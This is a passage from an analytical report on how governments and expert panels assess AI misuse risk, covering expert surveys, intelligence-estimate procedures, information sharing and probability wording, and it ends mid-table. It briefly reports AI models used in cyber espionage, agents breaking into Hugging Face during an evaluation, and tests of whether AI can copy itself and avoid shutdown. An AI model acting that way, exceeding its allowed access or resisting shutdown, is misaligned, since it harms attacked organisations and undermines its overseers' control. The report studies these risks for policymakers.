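A wave of ransomware that cost the world $150 billion would count in the MIT-led study even if it killed no one. The choice between mean and median may matter as much. If 80 experts out of 100 said 3% and the other 20 said 93%, the mean would be 21% and the median 3%. Saeri and colleagues publish a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, which measures uncertainty about the panel's mean rather than how far the experts disagreed. They disagreed sharply on catastrophic outcomes.

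The panel was also more likely than FRI's to give high answers, because some members had put themselves forward and each rated only the dangers they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that their experts had no proven record as forecasters. Only 20% of the people they invited through their database and nominations completed the survey.

One result suggests that the individual percentages are too high, or at least that "catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes. The experts gave each of 24 risks, including toxic content and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with sensible precautions. If the risks were independent, 5% for each would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks probably overlap, and they did not ask for the combined probability. Asking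 for it would be useful, because an expert who gave 5% to each risk but 20% to the chance of at least one catastrophe would have to explain how the two answers fit together.

The study's ranking of risks is more useful than its percentages, because the ranking would still hold if everyone's percentages were too high by a similar factor. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the three worst dangers by expected severity, and 26.8% of the experts named them as one of their top three concerns, more than named any other risk.

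### Facts, definitions and worldviews

FRI's 2023 project tried to find out why thoughtful people give such different estimates. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments. FRI therefore set up an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The subject was existential catastrophe, which is much broader than misuse, but the method works for any disputed risk.

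The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited governments' and the public's growing attention to AI. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

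Disagreements over facts are the easiest to work on, because evidence could in principle settle them. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between two opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. The groups also wanted different evidence, so a finding that changed one side's estimates would often leave the other's unchanged. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

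Definitions explained more of the disagreement. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of existential catastrophe, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That narrowed the gap from a factor of well over 100 to about 30. The sceptics expected much of the same harm as the concerned group, but later and with more survivors. The groups were therefore closer still on whether AI would cause any of several severe harms, including very low human well-being, in the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

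The remaining disagreement came from different worldviews. Many sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and their starting point was the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The two groups gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100 (90% and 88%), so they mostly disagreed about what would follow from it.

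Estimates of misuse risk differ for the same three reasons, but in different proportions. Whether laboratory leaks count is a matter of definition, and organisers can settle it by asking about leaks and attacks separately. How much a model helps a novice is a matter of fact, and estimates moved after a single trial, whereas eight weeks of argument hardly changed estimates of extinction risk. Disagreement about how far to trust the historical record is closer to a difference in worldview. Two analysts who disagree about why past attempts at biological terrorism failed could accept the same definition and the same trial result and still give very different estimates.

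Saeri and colleagues also identify disagreement over values. Their experts differed about who should deal with each risk, such as whether companies that rent out computing power should answer for harm done by their customers' AI. An official who treats this disagreement as a gap in the evidence will pay for studies that can't settle it.

Experts who disagree about probability can still agree on policy. Many of FRI's sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance. That holds for any measure that a 1% chance is enough to justify.

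## How groups of analysts reach a shared assessment

Governments usually ask their analysts to agree on one judgement of a risk before a minister makes a decision. A single judgement is easier to act on than ten different estimates, and it stops officials from quoting whichever analyst supports what they already wanted to do.

But analysts can agree in ways that leave the minister worse informed. People whose estimates are far apart can all accept a sentence such as "AI may contribute to serious attacks on hospitals", just as they can accept the developers' phrase "could not rule out", and the wording hides their disagreement. An analyst in the minority might also drop her objection to get the paper finished, and the minister would never learn that anyone had doubts. Whether a group avoids these outcomes depends partly on who writes the draft, who may object and who approves the final text.

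### US National Intelligence Estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, includes an account of how the agencies produce one:

1. A senior policymaker, military leader or member of Congress usually asks for the estimate.
2. A national intelligence officer, who is the council's specialist on the subject, writes terms of reference. These set the questions, the authors and the timetable, and the agencies comment on them.
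3. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council criticises it.
4. Representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line and decide how confident they are in each key judgement. The clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on discredited sources.
5. The heads of the agencies review the text at a board chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, and approve it.

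An agency that still disagrees may have its view included in the estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that the law requires alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the council partly decides which objections readers see. In the Iran estimate, the agencies agreed with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but the Department of Energy and the council were only moderately confident that the halt covered the whole programme.

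That agreement also depended on a definition in a footnote. The agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, which had made significant progress in 2007. A reader who missed the footnote could have concluded that Iran had stopped everything that might lead to a bomb. Analysts who agree that "AI-enabled attacks" are rare could mislead an official in the same way if they count only attacks that AI carries out from start to finish.

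The procedure normally takes at least several months. For a 2007 estimate on terrorism, the council began meeting on the terms of reference in October 2006, and the agencies received a draft the following May, according to an account on the security site OODA Loop. An estimate of a new AI model that took this long could be out of date before anyone approved it. OpenAI went from doubt about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to a firm finding in only 25 days.

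Rushing an assessment can also be risky. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in about four weeks, before Congress voted on going to war. They wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service attributes the failure partly to heavy reliance on widely accepted judgements and to very limited reporting from human sources, some of it false. The agencies also failed to convey how ambiguous the evidence was.

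Most analysts abroad also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which made the judgement look more reliable than it was. Suppose each of five agencies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all depend on the same informant, it could be as high as 20%. An official who hears that five organisations consider an AI model dangerous should therefore ask whether each ran its own tests or they all read the same system card.

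Some insiders doubt that the procedure is worth the effort. John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA, told the commission on the 2001 terrorist attacks that negotiation weakens the judgements. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials found that estimates seldom contained new analysis because the drafters were usually drawing on their own earlier work. Defenders of the procedure reply that it at least makes the agencies confront and describe their differences.

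It can do this only if analysts are free to object. A CIA paper lists keeping policymakers out of analysis and coordination as one of the safeguards for estimates. In 2025 the council cast doubt on links the White House had drawn between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pushed for changes to the report. Gabbard later dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office told the Associated Press, without giving examples, that the two opposed President Trump, and said she was working to end the politicisation of intelligence.

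The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts by July 2026. Officials interviewed for The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’: US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* said that the CIA had stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025 and that some analysts were avoiding conclusions at odds with the White House's views. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an official in the Director's office said the number of assessments was close to its historical level. Another version of the story, on Drudge Retort, adds that the CIA has recently resumed co-writing some assessments. If analysts do hold back, a unanimous estimate is worth less, because readers cannot tell whether the analysts agreed or were afraid to dissent.

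### The UK Joint Intelligence Committee

In Britain, most draft assessments come from the Joint Intelligence Organisation, a body of analysts that supports the prime minister and the National Security Council. Its subjects include emerging technology as well as traditional threats. Specialists from government departments and the intelligence agencies then question each draft in a Current Intelligence Group. Finally, senior representatives from across government review and endorse it in the Joint Intelligence Committee, so that ministers receive one agreed assessment.

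The British procedure includes policy officials. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the groups that discussed Iraq between 2001 and 2003 included specialists from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee at the time of the invasion, told the inquiry that the committee was the interface between intelligence and policy. Policy officials can make sure an assessment answers the question ministers face. But they may also know which answer their ministers want, which is why the CIA tried to exclude such officials.

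The head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation also chairs the committee, so the same official leads both the drafting and the approval. That saves time, but it gives the draft a powerful supporter. A committee also can't fully control what happens to its assessment afterwards, and someone who rewrites it for the public may leave out the doubts it expressed. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that the government's public dossier had not made clear enough how limited the intelligence was, although the committee's own assessments contained warnings.

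### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate science, rates evidence and scientific agreement separately, whereas intelligence assessments often combine them. Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate scientific agreement on the finding as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They state a probability separately, and only where the evidence supports one.

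Scientists write the IPCC's chapters, and outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to make sure it still matches the chapters. Governments can therefore block a sentence in the summary, but the detailed findings stay in the chapters, where readers can compare them with the summary.

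Nobody has formally applied the scheme to AI misuse, but some of the claims discussed so far might rate as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to help write malicious software | Robust | High |
| The models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists | Limited | High |
| AI will make lethal biological attacks much more frequent | Limited | Low |

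Without the evidence column, an official might assume that the claim about malicious software and the claim about novices are equally well supported. Developers have documented hundreds of cases that support the claim about malicious software, but the claim about novices depends mainly on the Active Site trial. After that trial, the views of the forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute moved much closer together. Repeating the trial with newer models could change their minds, whereas one more criminal case would change very little.

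Under this scheme, a panel can still leave out what its members cannot agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because it considered the science too poor to estimate them. "The Limits of Consensus" (Oppenheimer et al., *Science*, 2007) argued that the search for agreement can lead a panel to understate such extreme possibilities. A planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have built the sea wall too low. A panel on AI misuse could make the same mistake with new kinds of pathogen, where the experts disagree most and the possible harm is greatest.

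### Two scientific panels on AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is closer to a scientific review than to an intelligence estimate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. A team of writers drafts the text, takes comments from outside reviewers and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and has the final say. Because governments don't have to approve the wording, they can't weaken it, but they also haven't committed themselves to the findings.

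The International AI Safety Report generally handles disagreement by describing the competing positions. The 2025 edition, for example, reports that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, others think it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but take it seriously because of the possible harm. This is more honest than a sentence that everybody can accept, and the contributors do not have to endorse every point. But readers can't tell whether five experts or fifty hold each position, and the report does not grade evidence and agreement on a fixed scale as the IPCC does.

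The United Nations has since set up a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, explains that its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, and to inform policy without prescribing it.

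The panel's main product so far is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The panel plans shorter papers on particular subjects and a first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The members express "broad consensus" on the preliminary findings, and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This standard allowed 40 people from every region to publish within five months of their appointment, but officials cannot tell from the general disclaimer which member doubts which finding.

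The panel is confident that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, and it reports documented cases. It is vague about future misuse, warning that advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in fields from fraud to biotechnology, which both optimists and pessimists could agree with. The panel's comments on the evidence are more specific, and include the common criticism that companies set their own danger thresholds and design most of the tests.

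Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and both panels review much of the same published research, so an official should not count a conclusion they share as two independent findings. Although two of the UN panel's members come from the United States, US opposition could also limit its influence, because most leading developers are American.

### Arguing against the group on purpose

Organisers can also try to create disagreement before a group settles on an answer. One common technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list every plausible explanation and note which ones each piece of evidence contradicts. They keep the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

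Suppose a laboratory has used a covert service to ask an AI model about a dangerous virus, and analysts want to know whether the laboratory is developing a vaccine or a weapon. Vaccine researchers also study dangerous viruses, and they might use a covert service if the developer did not offer the model in their country. The laboratory's interest in the virus and its use of a covert service are therefore weaker evidence of a weapon than they first seem. If the laboratory published all its results and let foreign scientists inspect its work, that would be evidence against a weapons programme, though perhaps not decisive, since a state could hide the weapons work elsewhere.

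A simpler technique is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view, whether or not she believes the argument. The most ambitious technique is to give a rival team the same evidence and have it write a separate assessment.

The CIA tried rival teams in 1976. A board of presidential advisers thought official estimates of the Soviet Union were too complacent, and George H. W. Bush, then head of the agency, agreed to let outsiders examine the secret intelligence. Two outside teams studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defences. A third, usually called "Team B" and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. Its members already held a hard-line view of the Soviet Union, and they concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could win a nuclear war.

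Some of Team B's judgements were badly wrong. Anne Cahn, who studied the declassified papers, found that Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have one secretly. That reasoning treated missing evidence as support for the claim, so nothing could count against it. The CIA's own estimates also exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing the agency's analysts in the wrong direction.

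The organisers had made this result likely by choosing people who all leaned the same way. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the team's narrow range of views. The findings had also leaked to the press within weeks, which turned an exercise meant to improve an estimate into a public argument over defence spending. A government that wanted a second opinion on AI misuse would repeat the organisers' mistake if it recruited only researchers who had resigned in alarm, or only people whose companies sell the models. The two technical teams drew less criticism, probably because their questions were narrower and had answers that someone could eventually check.

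Experiments give only modest support to techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct answer. Those who had trained in the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who worked as they liked. The researchers then cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts. This was one exercise with a small group. The analysis of competing hypotheses may still help reviewers follow an analyst's reasoning, but agencies have little reason to assume that it makes conclusions more accurate.

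Devil's advocates have a mixed record. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups whose members agreed from the start mostly looked for information that supported their choice. An appointed devil's advocate reduced this bias less than members who really disagreed did. People may discount an objection if they know the objector is playing a part. An organiser would therefore do better to invite people who already disagree, and to collect their estimates privately before anyone speaks, as in a Delphi study.

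### Why governments and developers lack shared facts

Even a well-chosen group can't weigh evidence that its members aren't allowed to see. An intelligence agency might know that a certain laboratory belongs to a weapons programme, while a developer sees the laboratory's staff asking a model about a virus. Either fact alone might cause little concern, and both together would justify an investigation, but the agency and the developer may never share what they know.

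Classification makes it hard for the agency to share what it knows. Telling the developer which accounts to watch might reveal an informant or an intercepted message. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that knowledge of how hostile groups try to acquire and use dangerous AI abilities will remain highly classified. Developers then have to invent threat scenarios without knowing what real attackers are attempting.

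Developers hold back information as well. Some laws require disclosures, but the United Nations panel points out that government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. A company may fear that details of its model will reach competitors, or that a regulator will use a bad result against it. A government that sees only selected tests can't tell whether a rival's model is safer or merely less thoroughly tested.

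User privacy limits information sharing between AI developers and intelligence agencies, even when both want it. People tell chatbots about their health, legal problems and employers' secrets, and a company that passed conversations to intelligence agencies would lose their trust. Developers could share anonymous totals instead, but the UN panel found no common standard for analysing usage without exposing users, and totals would not reveal a single laboratory that an agency was looking for.

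Hersman expects these obstacles to matter more in biology than in cybersecurity, where companies and agencies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about attacks. In biology, where much of the threat information is highly sensitive, she finds no established channel between government and the AI industry.

### Proposals for sharing information

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses the gap in cybersecurity. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they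 release it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

Under this arrangement one official makes the decision, so the agencies don't have to agree. That is quick, but the result depends heavily on the NSA's judgement, and outsiders cannot examine classified tests. The month of access may be enough for hacking tests, given how fast OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra. It would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, though the order's tests do not cover biology.

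The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft went further, and Trump reportedly postponed signing it after technology executives objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. Companies that take part may have to answer more probing questions about their models' design and training data, so those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out. A compulsory scheme would prevent them from opting out, but companies might then share only what the law required.

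Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI threat fusion center, which would bring together information held by separate organisations so that someone can assess it as a whole. She cites the June 2026 dispute over two of Anthropic's models, in which she thinks the government and the company improvised because they had no shared factual basis. She wants trusted channels in place before a similar crisis in biology. In related proposals, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests a single federal point for combining information on AI risk, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share national-security intelligence with developers.

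Past fusion centers give reasons for caution. The United States created the National Counterterrorism Center after the attacks of 2001 so that agencies would pool what they knew. Late in 2025 the FBI stopped giving it some intelligence for several weeks in a dispute over an investigation, according to former officials quoted by The Straits Times. A new AI center that also depends on private companies could lose access more easily. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee found that much of the reporting from state and local fusion centers was useless for counterterrorism and that some of it threatened civil liberties. An AI center would face the same danger if it collected users' conversations on weak suspicion.

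Companies would also have a conflict of interest, because a center that relied on their data might later recommend restrictions on their products. The center could partly address this by establishing facts and leaving recommendations to others, as the UN panel does. Each side could also share only what the other needs. For example, an agency could give a list of warning signs to a few cleared employees at a developer, and the developer could report matches without handing over other users' conversations.

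None of this helps when the relevant facts are in another country. Reuters reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. If an AI system attacked a power company in one country from servers in the other, such a channel could help the two governments work out whether a state, a criminal gang or a runaway test was responsible. Even a short exchange might prevent retaliation against the wrong party.

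A channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Neither government is likely to admit to an operation it ordered, so the channel should be more useful for accidents and for criminals whom both sides want to stop than for espionage like the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group in 2025. The two governments do not yet use the same name for their talks, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September.

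## Stating likelihood and confidence to decision-makers

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while working through the text together.

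Readers were no more consistent in how they interpreted expressions of likelihood. In a CIA survey, analysts most often read "serious possibility" as 60% and policy officials most often read it as 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten percentage points of their group's most common answer.

Misunderstandings like this can affect decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the general who wrote the report thought readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

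### The American and British scales

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, but met too much resistance to make it official. Governments have since adopted similar charts. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists the terms that intelligence analysts must use for likelihood. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the current British probability yardstick.

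| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
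| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 40% chance that a gang will misuse a new model is "unlikely" on the American scale and "a realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges touch, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps, and no British term covers exactly 50%.

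Both governments treat confidence separately from likelihood. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An official who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high". British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what is causing the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it.

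### Confidence levels in practice

American analysts have struggled to apply the distinction. A National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024 but based on information up to April 2019, found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. "Moderate" had apparently become the default for most assessments, in which case readers learned very little from the label.

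Analysts have also used confidence in place of likelihood. In a 2017 assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that Russian President Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 US presidential election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that the key judgements used none of the probability terms defined in the assessment. Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true or only had less evidence for it.

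Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate completely. The university's paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that she has low confidence in this judgement. The paper calls this nonsensical, presumably because an analyst needs strong evidence to be almost certain of an invasion.

Very low probabilities are different, because they can be based on how rare an event has been. An analyst can sensibly put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic next year below 1%, since nobody has seen one, but have low confidence in that figure because nobody has tested novices with the newest models.

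The paper offers four options for confidence levels: clearer guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement, or no change. One possible replacement is to tell the official how far new evidence could move the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents did this when they said their 0.3% estimate would rise to 1.3% if half of novices using language models succeeded in the laboratory. An official learns more from that than from "moderate confidence" because she can see which trial to fund.

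### How two British assessments have held up

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has applied the yardstick to AI in two public assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). The table compares four of their judgements with the public evidence up to October 2026.

| NCSC judgement | Yardstick range | Outcome so far |
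|---|---|---|
| 2024: within two years AI will "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | About 95% or more | Plausible, but nobody has measured AI's share |
| 2024: more advanced uses "are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | About 25–35% | Apparently correct |
| 2025: AI tools will "highly likely expand access" to hacking ability | About 80–90% | Apparently correct |
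| 2025: "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely to 2027" | About 25–35% | In doubt |

The judgement about volume and impact is the hardest to check, because investigators can rarely tell whether an intruder used AI. The judgement about advanced uses fits the public record better, since the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work dates from September 2025, although a state could have done the same earlier without being caught. The NCSC also expected AI to help least with moving between computers inside a victim's network, and only 6.5% of the attackers Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 used Claude for that.

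The activist and the students in Anthropic's 2026 report support the judgement about wider access. The NCSC also wrote in the 2025 assessment, without a probability term, that only highly capable states would be able to harness AI's "full potential" in advanced operations in the near term. The same cases count against that statement, but nobody can settle whether the students reached AI's full potential because the NCSC didn't define it.

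The NCSC's doubts about fully automated attacks looked sound in 2025, when human operators still approved the main steps of the espionage campaign. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended network, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The NCSC's judgement is now largely out of date if it was about what AI can do. It may still hold if it was about criminals or spies launching such attacks, since the public record described so far contains no clear case, but the period it covers is not over.

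Even a clear case would not prove the NCSC wrong, because "unlikely" allows a chance of about one in three. Kent wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "unlikely" makes it sound much less so. A minister who read that automated attacks were unlikely might have postponed preparations that a 30% chance would have justified.

A fair test of the NCSC would check, across many of its judgements, whether about 30% of the events it called "unlikely" happened. Mandel and Barnes did this for Canadian intelligence forecasts, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe as surprisingly well calibrated. The test works only if the judgements can turn out to be false. Five of the NCSC's six key judgements from 2025 use "almost certainly", and it is hard to imagine evidence against one of them, that poor security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI.

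### Rare catastrophes on an ordinary scale

The yardsticks work fairly well for cybercrime, where many likelihoods lie between 5% and 95%, but they fail for rare catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the 2028 outbreak had a median of 0.3%, and the middle half of its answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. A British analyst would have to call all three figures "a remote chance", so readers would not see the 200-fold gap between the lowest and the highest. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.005% or 0.3%.

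This disagreement can change the decision. In the earlier example of a $1 billion safeguard and a $100 billion ban, an official should do nothing if the added risk is 0.005% a year, adopt the safeguard at 0.3%, and narrowly favour the ban at 1%. The phrase "a remote chance" does not help her choose among these three options.

The effect of AI can disappear in the same way. In Righetti's model, AI systems that pass two demanding tests raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, but both figures count as "remote" on the British scale.

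An official might also turn the phrase back into a number. If she used the middle of the British range, 2.5%, her estimate would be more than eight times the survey's median of 0.3%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, she would calculate 2,500 expected deaths a year instead of 300.

The term for a likelihood can change with the period it covers, even when the yearly risk stays the same. A 1% chance each year becomes a 9.6% chance over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), which is "very unlikely" instead of "remote" on the American scale. Two agencies could therefore use different terms for the same danger because one was thinking about next year and the other about the next decade.

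### What readers make of probability words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether they do. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois sentences from an IPCC climate report and asked what probabilities the scientists had meant by terms such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, while others could open the table of definitions at any time.

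For each sentence, the volunteers gave a best guess and the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. Across the four main terms, the volunteers' ranges fell entirely within the official ones only 6% of the time without the table and only 13.5% of the time with it. Best guesses were too close to the middle of the scale, so people took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable.

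A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested printing the numbers inside the sentences. It covered 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. One group had the usual translation table, and the other saw the range beside every term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the ranges printed, the share of estimates that matched the official meaning rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's news report *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. For "very unlikely", Budescu reports a rise from 16% to 32%.

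The improvement occurred in every sample, and printing the range adds only a few characters. But even then, most answers were still outside the official range. The definitions may be part of the problem. Budescu and three other researchers based new ranges on how Americans ordinarily use the words. When they applied these to answers from Britain and Australia, about 40% matched, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. The British government says it similarly chose its yardstick's terms to fit an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

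The participants were members of the public, and officials who read assessments every week may do better. Even so, the results are a reason to put numbers next to each judgement. The NCSC prints the yardstick near the top of each assessment and then uses only the words, so a reader who goes straight to one paragraph sees no numbers.

### The case for words

Many practitioners think numbers would mislead officials more than words do. The British government uses words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Kent, who called his opponents the "poets", thought their best argument was that many readers are poets too and take only a general impression from a text, however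 carefully an analyst words it.

Words are also quicker to use. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that much of the best work reaches officials in a phone call or an email, where nobody consults a seven-part scale. Only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the official framework. The analyst proposes four broader categories that analysts might use, and predicts that they would also be more accurate.

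Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether finer distinctions carry information. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts, then rounded each one to the midpoint of the range that a word would cover and scored them again.

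They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
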